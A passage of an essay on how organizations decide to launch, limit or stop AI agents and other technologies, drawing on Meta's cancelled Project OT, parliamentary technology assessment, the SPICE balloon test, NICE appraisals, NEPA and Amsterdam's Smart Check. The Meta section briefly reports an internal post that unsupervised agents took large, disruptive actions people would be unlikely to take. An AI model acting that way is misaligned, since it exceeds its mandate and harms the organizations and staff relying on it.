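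For an agent, the simplest place to look is the sponsor's annual targets. A target of "three agents live by December" rewards launching, while "three proposals tested by December" can be met whether or not any agent is deployed. The organization could also tell the team before the trial what it will work on next if the project ends. This costs little and avoids Simester and Zhang's problem better than a large bonus for stopping would. There is no good evidence yet that it changes decisions, but Da Rin and colleagues' results are a strong reason to remove targets that count only progress.

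### Bad news that does not travel upward

Sometimes the people who could stop a project don't know that it is failing. Mark Keil and other researchers who study failing software projects have described how staff close to the work can know about serious problems while senior managers continue to receive optimistic reports. Staff may fear blame, or hope to fix the problem before anyone asks. This can happen even if nobody lies, because a warning can weaken each time someone passes it on. If it has to pass through four managers and each has an 80% chance of passing it on at full strength, it has a 41% chance of reaching the top intact.

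The drug studies fit this account. Progression pay did harm in the phase where teams had the most information that their superiors lacked, which suggests that the pay scheme and the missing information caused the harm together. Chief executives can also hold back bad news. If those with more of their wealth in shares are slower to drop a delayed drug, one plausible reason is that they don't want to announce the decision to investors.

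A board should be suspicious of a project whose status is reported as green every month until just before its deadline. It should also be suspicious of reports that list activity, such as tests run and staff trained, but never give the error rate. The board, or someone working for it, needs to see the raw results and talk to the testers without the sponsor in the room, because adding more reporting levels won't help.

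Checking a drug team's optimism takes another trial, but an outsider can check an agent's work directly if there is a good log. Suppose the refund agent makes a serious mistake in 15% of cases and its sponsor describes it as "nearly ready". A reviewer who picks 20 cases at random from the log has a 96% chance of finding at least one such mistake, and the review might take an afternoon.

### Pressure to adopt AI

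Some pressure to continue comes from outside the project. At a manufacturer whose IT employee S&P Global interviewed, it came from senior executives. When leaders have promised AI to a board or investors, stopping one agent can look like abandoning the strategy.

Companies that order staff to use AI can make this worse by measuring use instead of results. Leaked documents from Meta set a target for 65% of engineers to use AI to write over three-quarters of their committed code in the first half of 2026, according to Particle.news' *Meta Accelerates AI Pivot With Training, Coding Targets and New 'Pod' Roles*. Guidance also tied performance reviews to what staff achieved with AI. An engineer could meet the code target without improving anything customers use, and would risk missing it by giving up a poor tool.

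Competition adds pressure, because an organization hears about its rivals' launches but rarely about the agents they rejected. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its commitments to pause, and a retailer can make the same argument even though it has much less reason to. Vendors want another year's contract, and they can answer almost any failed test by saying that the next model will fix the problem. Models improve so quickly that the vendors will sometimes be right.

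That makes the argument hard to dismiss, but it rarely justifies continuing the project. The vendor will release its next model whether or not the retailer keeps six people on the refund agent. The retailer can stop now, keep its test cases, and run them again when the new model arrives.

An organization with an "AI-first" order could reword the order so that a documented decision against an agent also satisfies it. For example, each department might have to assess one agent by the end of the year instead of launching one. A department with a bad agent could then stop it without having to report a missed target. The change would also show whether leadership wants useful agents or only wants to say it has them.

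### Meta's cancelled plan

Meta is the most detailed recent example of this pressure, and of a company partly resisting it. In January 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and other leaders drew up Project OT (Organization Transformation). Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would oversee it. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that executives considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%. They planned two waves of changes, in May and November.

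Meta's plan drew on AI start-ups in Asia that its executives had visited or studied. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* describes an internal playbook that called for replacing teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, to be called "builders". In an early pilot, small teams worked in four-week sprints instead of following six-month product plans. In a post quoted in Arise TV's *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*, a vice-president compared this approach to basketball, where a fast break lets a team take more shots. Drug companies once used the same comparison to justify having as many drug candidates as possible.

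*220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) says that in March, infrastructure teams reported signs that the growing volume of AI-generated code was making systems less reliable. In April, an internal post said that unsupervised agents were taking large, disruptive actions that people would be unlikely to take. It is unclear whether these early written warnings reached the people planning the restructuring.

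Meanwhile, discontent was growing among employees. Reuters had reported in March that Meta might lay off 20% or more of its workforce, though Meta called the report "speculative". Meta also installed software on US employees' computers to record keystrokes and mouse movements for training its agents, and many employees feared they were training their own replacements. In Meta's internal survey, favourable sentiment fell from 74% to 55%.

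On the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round of layoffs. Meta still cut about 8,000 jobs the next day, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles that week, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026).

Internal figures that Reuters obtained show how far the results fell short of the plan.

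| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or improved features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent resolving incidents | +70% |

The first two rows don't measure quite the same thing, because some infrastructure work never leads to a new feature. Incidents also rose much less than code changes did, so the figures don't show that each change had become riskier. But each incident took about 21% more staff time to resolve, which a count of code changes doesn't include. If Meta cut a team by 60%, each remaining person would have to produce 2.5 times as much to maintain the team's output. A 36% increase in features falls far short of that, even without the extra incidents.

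These numbers may not have ended the plan. Cornelißen presents the case as hopeful because Meta recognized the problem from its own data and cancelled the second wave in time. But Cornelißen also dates the post with the code and feature figures to early June, after the cancellation. Hackers used Meta's new AI support tool to get into well-known Instagram accounts in June, also after the cancellation. Executives may have seen similar figures earlier, since Reuters reports signs of disappointing productivity gains in internal data by 19 May. Staff anger and investors' doubts about spending were also growing, and Reuters could not determine which of these changed Zuckerberg's mind.

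Meta confirmed that Project OT existed but described the cuts as scenarios, which always included moving people to other work. It said it had never planned to cut 60% of its whole workforce, and that nobody had assumed every scenario would go ahead. In July, Zuckerberg told employees that agents hadn't progressed as fast as he had expected, but predicted improvement within three to six months. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* notes that he may only have paused the plan, since his promise covered only company-wide layoffs in 2026. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June, and the agents remained in use.

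Meta therefore decided against relying on its agents to replace a second group of employees, though not against the agents themselves. This is still an important kind of refusal, and dividing the plan into two waves made it much easier. Cancelling layoffs six months before they happen costs little, whereas rehiring people after an agent fails can be slow and expensive, and some won't come back. An organization that plans to replace staff with an agent should keep enough of them to run the old process until it has shown that the agent can do the job. Otherwise it may have to continue with a bad agent because nobody is left to do the work.

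### When persistence is right

Continuing a project against the odds can do good. Guenzel and Liu found that companies which continued because of delays were more likely to bring drugs to market for diseases with few existing treatments, so some patients may have got a useful drug because a company was reluctant to give up. The additional drugs had slightly more reports of harmful side effects, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

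Other patients bore part of the harm, because after a delay, companies started fewer new projects, especially for other diseases. Nobody can identify who would have benefited from the projects that were never started, so it is hard to say whether patients gained overall. "Excess" commitment here means more commitment than the study's model would predict, and it isn't always harmful.

A difficult project can also teach people something that an easy one can't. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) found that novel drug candidates were more likely than minor variations on existing drugs to inspire later successes. Minor variations are easier to evaluate, so a company that judges each project alone may choose too many of them. A retailer's first agent might similarly leave it with test cases, a reliable log and staff who know what to ask a vendor.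 These benefits are reasons to finish a good trial, but not to launch an agent that has failed it, because the retailer keeps most of what it learned whether or not it launches the agent.

Pangalos describes a good decision to stop as "I’ve tested the hypothesis and it does or doesn’t work." If the payment system was offline for half of a test, the retailer hasn't yet learned whether the agent works, and trying again is reasonable. Trying again is much less reasonable after the agent has clearly failed a clean test. Sponsors who want to continue should be able to say what has changed since the last test, what the next one will show and when. If they can only point to what the project has already cost, they are probably escalating.

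### Why reviewers may refuse too much

Reviewers have incentives too, but theirs favor refusal. Everyone will know who approved an agent that leaks customers' data, but hardly anyone, even among the customers who would have benefited, will notice if a reviewer refuses an agent that would have worked.

Suppose an agent would earn the retailer $100,000 if it worked and cost the retailer $200,000 if it failed. The retailer should approve it if the chance of success is above 67%. Now suppose the reviewer expects ten times as much blame for a failure as credit for a success. The reviewer will approve it only if the chance is above 91%. An agent with an 80% chance of success would be worth $40,000 to the retailer on average, but this reviewer would refuse it.

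Large drug companies seem to show a similar caution about new ideas. *The economics of missed opportunities* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that Danielle Li, an economist at MIT, and two colleagues found that these companies tend to wait until they are in especially good financial shape before pursuing novel drugs. This finding concerns investment choices, so it supports the argument about reviewers only indirectly. The hospitals' published decisions give little sign that they refuse too often because of risk, though a count of decisions is unlikely to reveal such caution in a committee that can only advise.

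Overly cautious reviewers often ask for one more safeguard. A reviewer who keeps asking but can't say which safeguards would be enough may be trying to avoid a decision. Another sign of excessive caution is a refusal that describes the possible harm in detail but doesn't estimate the lost benefit. The retailer could require estimates of both, and judge its reviewers on the good agents they refused as well as the bad ones they approved. It is difficult to know which refused agents would have been good, but the retailer could follow a few refused proposals and see how similar agents perform at other companies.

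Reviewers' caution cannot be relied on to offset sponsors' enthusiasm. Reviewers may let a chief executive's favourite project continue after a bad trial because few of them want to oppose it, yet reject a clerk's modest proposal because refusing it is safe. The organization could then deploy too many bad agents and too few good ones. To check for this, it could compare how reviewers treated similarly risky proposals from senior and junior sponsors.

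## Judgement from outside the organization

An agent's sponsors usually gain from a launch and its reviewers may gain from a refusal, so an organization may want the opinion of someone who gains from neither. Governments have sought such opinions on new technologies since the 1970s through technology assessment, in which a body that does not build or sell a technology studies its wider effects to inform a public decision. Most of these bodies can only advise. Some other outside bodies have stronger powers, such as withholding money or deciding which treatments a health service must pay for.

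### Offices that advise parliaments

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Members had to vote on projects such as a supersonic airliner, and much of their information came from the agencies and companies that wanted to build them. Congressional committees usually requested the office's studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, approved them. Staff then carried out each study with outside experts, often over more than a year. The reports generally compared policy options without recommending one, and Congress was free to ignore them.

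Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting the budget. OTA cost about $20 million a year and had produced around 750 reports. Critics complained that some came out after the votes they were meant to inform.

Several European parliaments set up similar offices, including France's in 1983, Britain's in 1989 and Germany's in 1990. In France, members of parliament lead the studies, while the German parliament hires a research institute. The British office mostly writes short briefings. None of these offices can stop a project.

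The Danish Board of Technology, founded in the mid-1980s, also consulted ordinary citizens. In its consensus conferences, about 15 people with no special knowledge of a technology spent two weekends learning about it and choosing their questions. They then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a joint report. The report did not bind parliament but could influence it. In 1987 a panel on gene technology opposed public funding for the genetic modification of animals, and parliament left such projects out of its first national biotechnology research programme. Some members of parliament may already have had doubts, so the panel may not have been the only cause, but its timing was good because parliament was still deciding what to fund.

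### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why good timing is hard. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Stilgoe, 2015, *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*).

The furniture retailer would face the same dilemma with its refund agent. In the first month, it could switch the agent off and give the work back to its two clerks, but it would know little about how customers might exploit the agent. After two years it would know much more, but the clerks might have left and the warehouse might have rebuilt its software around the agent.

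Stilgoe explains that Collingridge wanted to find out what makes technologies inflexible and to keep them "corrigible", meaning open to correction. For the retailer, this could mean signing a short contract, keeping a clerk who still handles some refunds, and storing records in a format that other software can read. These measures cost money, but they reduce the need to predict everything before launch.

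The dilemma also doesn't excuse every late reaction, because sometimes the knowledge was available early and nobody with power acted on it. Stilgoe gives the example of asbestos, whose risks people anticipated more than a century before anyone controlled them effectively.

### The SPICE balloon test

The funder of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a British research project, required the team to satisfy an outside panel before a test. The project studied whether spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth. Scientists at Bristol looked for suitable particles, engineers at Cambridge worked on how to deliver them, and researchers at Oxford studied the likely effects on the climate.

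The engineers wanted to test a small version of one delivery system, a balloon holding up a long hose. The balloon would float one kilometre above a field in Norfolk, a twentieth of the full system's height, while a pump sent about 150 litres of water up the hose. The water would evaporate before reaching the ground. The scientists, their universities and outside observers largely agreed that the test posed little direct risk.

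The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), nevertheless put a stage gate before the test. The team could not go ahead until it had satisfied five criteria:

- It had identified the risks of the test, could manage them, and had shown that they were acceptable.
- The test complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to the public.
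- It had described possible future uses and effects of the technology, and had a way to keep reviewing them.
- It had a way to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

An independent panel, including natural scientists, engineers, social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group, judged the team's answers in June 2011. It found that the team had met the first two criteria but needed to do more on the other three. An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two, so it would probably have let the test proceed.

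The team announced the test that September. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reports that 60 organizations signed a petition asking the government to cancel it. ETC Group, the environmental organization that promoted the petition, called the project "the Trojan Hose" and said the test would send the wrong signal after an international moratorium on geoengineering. Other opponents feared that research into cooling the planet would give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. EPSRC postponed the test to allow more discussion with the public, and winter weather made it hard to fly the balloon before spring.

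In May 2012 the project's leader, Matt Watson, announced that all the partners had agreed to cancel the test. He gave three reasons in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012), a post on his blog. First, no international agreement governed such research, and Watson felt that even a harmless demonstration was "somewhat premature", though many colleagues disagreed. Second, someone had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project began, and the team learned the details only a year into the work. The researchers had agreed not to profit from SPICE, so this looked like a serious conflict of interest. Third, resolving these issues would take time, and the test would become less useful as the project neared its end. Watson wrote that any further postponement would therefore amount to cancellation.

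The rest of SPICE continued in the laboratory and on computers, and the engineers tested how wind affects a tether by flying kites.

### How much the stage gate mattered

Team members gave different weight to the gate. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, blamed the cancellation on the long wait for EPSRC's permission. He explained that the team couldn't spend the funder's money on something the funder had told them not to do. However, Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names Hunt as one of three people behind the patent application. He considered patents a normal part of engineering, so he may have been less inclined than Watson to see this one as a reason to stop.

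Without the gate, the balloon would probably have flown in autumn 2011, because nobody else involved seems to have had both the power and the wish to stop a legal, low-risk experiment. The gate also delayed the test, so it was still pending when the patent became a problem.

But the gate alone did not stop the test. The panel never rejected it, and EPSRC only postponed it. The petition added pressure, the patent divided the team, and because the project had a limited life, the postponed test never took place. Peter Cox, a climate scientist at Exeter, told the Science Media Centre that failure to clear the gate was reason enough to postpone the trial, but regretted that the team had cancelled it.

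The cancellation doesn't seem to have set research back much. John Shepherd, who had chaired a Royal Society report on geoengineering, described the balloon as an optional extra to more important research. David Keith, a leading geoengineering researcher, had never seen the point of the test, because he thought the main problems were environmental risk and who would control the technology, not the cost of delivery. But when researchers discussed the test with members of the public, they found that almost all of them were willing to let it proceed, although very few were comfortable with using the technology itself. The petition was therefore a poor guide to public opinion of the test.

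Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the panel, and Richard Owen wrote in *Nature* that the framework should have been in place before anyone conceived the project, and that the team should not have announced a date until it had met the criteria (quoted in The Reluctant Geoengineer, 2011). An announced date makes a pause look like a failure, so an organization that tells customers its agent will launch on 1 March will find it harder to wait until April.

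### Refusing treatments on published criteria

Health technology assessment compares a treatment's benefits and costs, usually to decide whether a health service should pay for it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this. NICE has more power than OTA had. When it recommends a medicine, the National Health Service (NHS) must fund it, normally within three months, according to NICE's *What is technology appraisal guidance?*. When it doesn't, the NHS has no such duty, and few patients get the medicine.

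In a public consultation on its methods, NICE wrote that its committees will not recommend a technology if its benefits are unproven or if it is not a good use of NHS resources. To judge whether it is a good use of resources, a committee estimates the cost of each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in full health or its equivalent. If a new drug costs £16,000 more than the current treatment and gives patients half a QALY more, it costs £32,000 per extra QALY. That is above NICE's old standard range of £20,000 to £30,000 but within the range of £25,000 to £35,000 in use since spring 2026.

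NICE refuses about one in ten of the medicines it decides on. The table compares figures from NICE's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) with a count from *Access to medicines in England* (2026) by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association.

| Evaluations | Total | Recommended | Refused | Ended without a decision | Refused, as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed or ended by NICE, April 2025 to March 2026 | 98 | 66 | 7 | 25 | 10% |
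| Uses of medicines that EU regulators approved in 2022–2025 and NICE considered | 220 | 159 | 16 | 45 | 9% |

The evaluations that ended without a decision matter more than the refusals. NICE ends an appraisal when the company submits no evidence or its evidence falls short of the requirements. Some companies may submit nothing because they expect a refusal. Counting all the appraisals that ended this way as refusals would raise the 2025–26 refusal rate from 10% to 33%. That would overstate refusals, since companies can have other reasons for not applying, but patients go without the medicine either way.

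Refusals have become less common. In *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026) reported that 87.0% of decisions had been positive since NICE began giving extra weight to severe diseases in 2022, compared with 82.5% under the previous rules. Since 2000, 85% of all recommendations have been positive, according to NICE's *Technology appraisal data*.

Many of NICE's positive decisions restrict who can receive the medicine. NICE calls a recommendation "optimised" if it covers only some of the patients the medicine is licensed for. In 2024–25 it made 33 such recommendations, 43% of its decisions, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Drugs and Medical Treatments*. A company may also lower its price to avoid a refusal. NICE's power to refuse therefore affects many more medicines than the seven it turned down. Similarly, a hospital's AI committee can change a proposal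 without rejecting it.

Published criteria don't protect NICE from political pressure. NICE's *Rationale for implementation approach* explains that the new threshold followed a direction from ministers and was not a typical change of methods. The chairman, Sharmila Nebhrajani, defends this by arguing that an elected government should decide how much to spend on health. NICE expects the change to allow three to five more recommendations a year. Because the threshold is published, outsiders can see that it changed, which they could not if the committees had quietly become more lenient.

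It is too early to measure the effect of NICE's higher cost-effectiveness threshold. Andrews and Macaulay, in *Have NICE's increased cost-effectiveness thresholds improved technology appraisal outcomes?*, found no refusals between the announcement of the change in December 2025 and 24 March 2026, when it took effect. But the numbers were small, and NICE had planned to pause borderline appraisals until then.

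NICE will soon judge some AI in a similar way. In February 2026 it launched a programme for health technologies other than medicines, and AI tools that help identify prostate and breast cancer are among its first two topics. These tools are not agents, but the programme will test whether criteria developed for medicines can work for software.

### The option of doing nothing

Environmental impact assessment gives an organization a way to consider refusal every time, even if nobody asks for it. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency planning a project with significant environmental effects must compare it with alternatives, including "no action". For example, an agency proposing a road through a forest has to describe what would happen to the forest and the traffic if the road were not built.

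Older federal guidance, reposted as *What does the "no action" alternative include?*, applied this rule even to agencies acting under a court order, because the comparison gives decision-makers a benchmark. Under the guidance, agencies should also include what other people would do if the agency did not act. If refusing permission for a railway would lead someone to build a road, the analysis should cover the extra lorries. The White House withdrew the regulations behind this guidance in 2025, but the Act still refers to analysing the effects of not going ahead.

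Nobody appears to have published how often agencies choose no action. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that government-wide data on the number and type of most National Environmental Policy Act analyses were not readily available. Even a count of final decisions would leave out projects that agencies dropped before finishing the analysis.

Most federal actions never get a detailed comparison. Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, reports that 91% of energy-related actions fall under categorical exclusions, which exempt types of action that normally have little effect. Agencies examine large solar projects more closely than small ones. *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, by Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues, found that only 1.9% (about 650) of 33,976 Forest Service decisions between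 2005 and 2018 had a full impact statement.

Even when an agency makes the comparison, it doesn't have to choose the least harmful option. It can describe the damage accurately and then go ahead. An agency that has already settled on a plan can also make the alternatives look worse than they are. The duty to consider taking no action is therefore weaker than NICE's power to refuse, but it requires the agency to write down what it would gain and lose by stopping.

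### Pressure from affected people

Outsiders sometimes judge a system without being asked. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 automated systems that critics wanted an organization to give up. Of these, 24 had ended in at least one place where they were in use or planned. They used news reports, court documents and other public sources to build a timeline for each case, and found six phases. The phases can overlap or repeat, and some cases skip one.

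| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn that a system exists or causes harm | Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for over a year before a report revealed it |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence | Nurses in Missouri helped estimate how a proposed algorithm would change home care for 1,200 patients |
| Dissemination | Critics tell a wider audience | The Associated Press reported on a tool that Oregon used to screen child welfare cases |
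| Dialogue | The organization answers its critics | An executive at a US eating disorder charity accused a critic of its chatbot of lying, then retracted the accusation |
| Decision | The organization repairs, keeps or abandons the system | Twitter stopped using an algorithm that cropped users' pictures |
| Death | The organization deals with what the system leaves behind | UK exam boards replaced grades that an algorithm had adjusted with teachers' assessments |

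Publicity seemed to speed up many of these decisions. Oregon decided to drop its tool two weeks after the Associated Press story. Organizations also gave up consumer products faster than systems used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone chatbots were easier to shut down than algorithms that other processes depended on, as Collingridge would have expected. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to quickly find another way to assess people.

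Challenging Idaho's home care cuts in court was slow and expensive. Lawyers for the people affected spent about 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement. Missouri, by contrast, made its plans public before using its algorithm and dropped them before it could affect anyone's care.

The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documents, which probably favours cases with a lot of press coverage and exaggerates the importance of that coverage. They also note that organizations may have had private reasons, such as cost or pressure from shareholders. And a successful campaign doesn't prove that the critics were right. Some of the systems also had supporters, and a viral post could lead an organization to drop a useful one.

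Other customers may keep using a system after one drops it. Palo Alto ended its contract with the predictive policing company PredPol, but the company still had contracts with dozens of US cities and later changed its name to Geolitica. An organization considering an agent could ask the vendor which customers have stopped using it, why, and whether the product has had another name.

Some critics doubt that consulting people about a system's design goes far enough. *From access and transparency to refusal* (James, Hynes and colleagues, 2023) argues that efforts to make public algorithms more transparent or inclusive can leave the unequal power behind them unchanged. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show that refusal usually leads to better results. But it does identify a weakness in many consultations, in which organizations ask people how a system should work but not whether it should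 exist.

### What an organization can copy

The furniture retailer could get an outside judgement on its refund agent without a permanent office by asking a security tester from another company, a consumer adviser and an experienced refund clerk from another shop. It needs this mix because ethicists alone might overlook a token that can delete the customer ledger, and engineers alone might have approved the SPICE balloon after considering only its safety. As in the Danish conferences, members also need time to learn about the system before they judge it.

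Outsiders can lose their independence if the agent's sponsor chooses and pays the panel, because its members will know which answer is likely to get them invited back. The board should appoint them for a fixed term and pay them the same amount whatever they conclude. Everyone involved, including the sponsors, should declare any patents, shares or bonuses at the start. SPICE's patent would have done less damage if the whole team had known about it from the first day.

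A panel also takes time. Suppose the retailer receives 50 AI proposals a year and a panel reviews them one at a time, spending four weeks on each. The panel would need almost four years to review one year's proposals. If it reviewed only the five that involve moving money or deleting records, it would need 20 weeks. NEPA's categorical exclusions rest on the same sensible idea, though someone other than the sponsor should decide which proposals qualify for an exclusion. The panel also needs a deadline, so that a slow answer doesn't become a refusal by default. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, published a paper complaining that court orders under NEPA had delayed hundreds or even thousands of projects, while conceding that no one knows the true number.

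Managers can ignore advice they don't like. Amsterdam trialled an algorithm for checking welfare applications even though a council representing benefit recipients objected. EPSRC's gate had an effect because the funder controlled the money. The retailer could give its panel similar leverage by withholding the agent's payment credential until the board has answered each of the panel's objections in writing. A full veto would be stronger, but the panel might become too cautious because it would not bear the consequences of a wrongful refusal.

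Published criteria make both kinds of mistake easier to challenge. If the retailer tells staff in advance what an agent must achieve, a sponsor can contest an unfair refusal and a clerk can object to a lenient approval. NICE's unfinished appraisals are another reason to count withdrawn proposals.

Every proposal should include a no-action option, and the people who do the work now should write it, because sponsors have an incentive to make the current process look hopeless. For the refund agent, the clerks would describe what will happen to the nine-day wait without the agent, taking into account any improvements already under way in the warehouse. They should also say what staff are likely to do if the board refuses. If some would paste customers' complaints into their own chatbots, the comparison should include that risk.

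Consultation is most useful before the retailer signs a contract or announces a launch date. The retailer should ask customers whether they want an agent to handle refunds at all, and include people who might have trouble with one, such as those who write poor English. Customers who come forward with complaints often know about problems that others have missed, but, as with the SPICE petition, they may not speak for everyone else, so a random sample of customers is a useful check.

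## Taking the decision, recording it and keeping to it

An organization can set good conditions for launching an agent, test it and consult outsiders, and still launch it because nobody decided whether it should. In a survey of 700 senior business leaders by the consultancy Emergn, reported by CIO Dive, only 30% said their organization considers it normal to shut down an underperforming AI or transformation project. Nearly half said projects usually stop only after they have used up significant time and money. Emergn advises companies on such projects, so it benefits if leaders think their companies manage them badly. Even if the survey overstates the problem, it takes little effort to schedule a meeting where leaders can decide to end a project.

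### The decision meeting

The usual model for this meeting comes from Robert Cooper, a Canadian researcher who developed the stage-gate method for new products in the 1980s. Each gate has three parts: the papers the team must deliver, the criteria for judging them, and a decision. The decision can be go, kill, hold or recycle (send the project back for more work). Failing any "must-meet" criterion ends the project. The gatekeepers, who are the managers in control of the money and staff for the next stage, score the other criteria.

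In a 2008 article, Cooper complained that at many companies, projects slow down at each gate but are never stopped there. One maker of communications equipment added each project to the business's sales forecast as soon as it passed the first gate. Removing the project after that would have left a gap in the forecast, so the later gates were a formality. An organization considering an agent can avoid this by keeping the expected savings out of its budget until the final decision.

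For the furniture retailer's refund agent, six people would be enough: the operations director, the sponsor, a refund clerk, the head of security, a lawyer, and the person from finance who ran the test. The sponsor presents the case and answers questions, then leaves before the others discuss it.

One named person should make the decision, because in a group everyone can assume that someone else has checked the details. Here that person is the operations director, who will be responsible for the refunds whether or not the agent is deployed. If the director is also the sponsor, another executive should decide.

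Giving everyone a veto would make the meeting too cautious. Suppose each of six people has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good agent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If only two people have vetoes, the chance falls to about 10%. The retailer could give vetoes to the head of security and the lawyer, and require anyone using a veto to cite a no-go condition written down before the test. Anyone else could have an objection recorded.

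Everyone should receive the papers a week ahead:

- the original page of no-go conditions, with the date of any change
- the raw test results, set beside those conditions
- a list of everything the agent's credentials can reach
- the comparison with the alternatives, including no action
- a statement from the people who do the work now

The group needs the raw results because more than one in five respondents to Emergn's survey said status reports look more optimistic than reality, and one in six said people alter bad news before it reaches senior leaders.

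At the meeting, the group should first check the results against the conditions. If the agent has failed any of them, the project ends, and the sponsor can't argue that the benefits make up for the failure. If it has passed them all, each person writes down a view before the discussion starts, so that the director doesn't influence the clerk. The director then chooses one of four outcomes and fills in the matching part of the form.

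| Outcome | What the director must write down |
|---|---|
| Launch | Who owns the agent, and exactly which permissions it gets |
| Restricted deployment | Which permissions the agent doesn't get, and what evidence would justify adding them |
| Deferral | What information is missing, who will get it, and the date on which the proposal lapses |
| Non-deployment | The findings that decided it, and what would have to change for a new proposal |

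### A form with no box for refusal

Some organizations don't list rejection among the possible decisions. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (Batchelder and Dale, 2026), an article in the American Hospital Association's magazine for trustees, describes the AI committee at North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont. The hospital set up the committee after its physicians asked whether patients should consent to software that records and summarizes their appointments. The committee's members come from clinical care, IT, operations, compliance and medical ethics. The request form covers the tool's purpose, risks, data, cost and human oversight, and names a business owner who will report on the results. The committee can then recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral, with a written summary.

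The committee may still turn tools down in practice, for example by deferring them until the requester gives up. But then the requester can't tell whether to fix the tool or look for another. A member who thinks a tool should never go into use also has to argue for an option the form doesn't offer.

Batchelder and Dale write that the hospital created the committee to make adoption safer and "not to slow down innovation". They worry that hesitating over AI will leave rural hospitals further behind large ones. This is a fair concern at a hospital almost two hours from the nearest major centre, where patients could lose a lot if the committee wrongly refused a tool. But adding a fourth outcome wouldn't force the committee to use it. Dale co-chairs the committee and Batchelder runs the consulting firm that sponsored the article, so a more critical account might have said more about tools that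 failed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's decision to stop Smart Check is one of the best-documented decisions to stop an AI system. Smart Check was a predictive model, not an agent, but the city had to answer the same questions. Most of the details come from a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

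When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to select applications for investigation more accurately, so that it would investigate fewer people and find more of the errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city mainly wanted to protect people from debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million each year.

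Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. As safeguards, the city left out gender, nationality and age, along with postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity, and chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect. Employees also checked each flagged application, and another employee made the final decision on benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register.

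The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. In response, the city used fewer variables and dropped age, but in March 2022 the council still called on it to stop. The council argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

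The city then tested the model for bias, which it defined as wrongly flagging some groups more often than others. It also tested its own caseworkers, which organizations rarely do.

| Who chose the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Men, and people without Dutch nationality. The rate for non-Western nationalities was nearly twice the rate for Western ones |
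| Corrected model, in testing | No difference between Dutch and other nationals |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

To correct the first model, the team gave less weight in the training data to applicants with non-Western nationalities who had made significant errors, and more weight to similar applicants with Western nationalities. In internal tests, the corrected model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

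Neither result held up in the 2023 pilot, when the city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the model while a person also reviewed each one. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also returned, this time against the groups that caseworkers already treated worse. One possible reason is that the training data covered only people already selected for investigation, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants. In their own analysis, the journalists found that the model also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city had not checked for.

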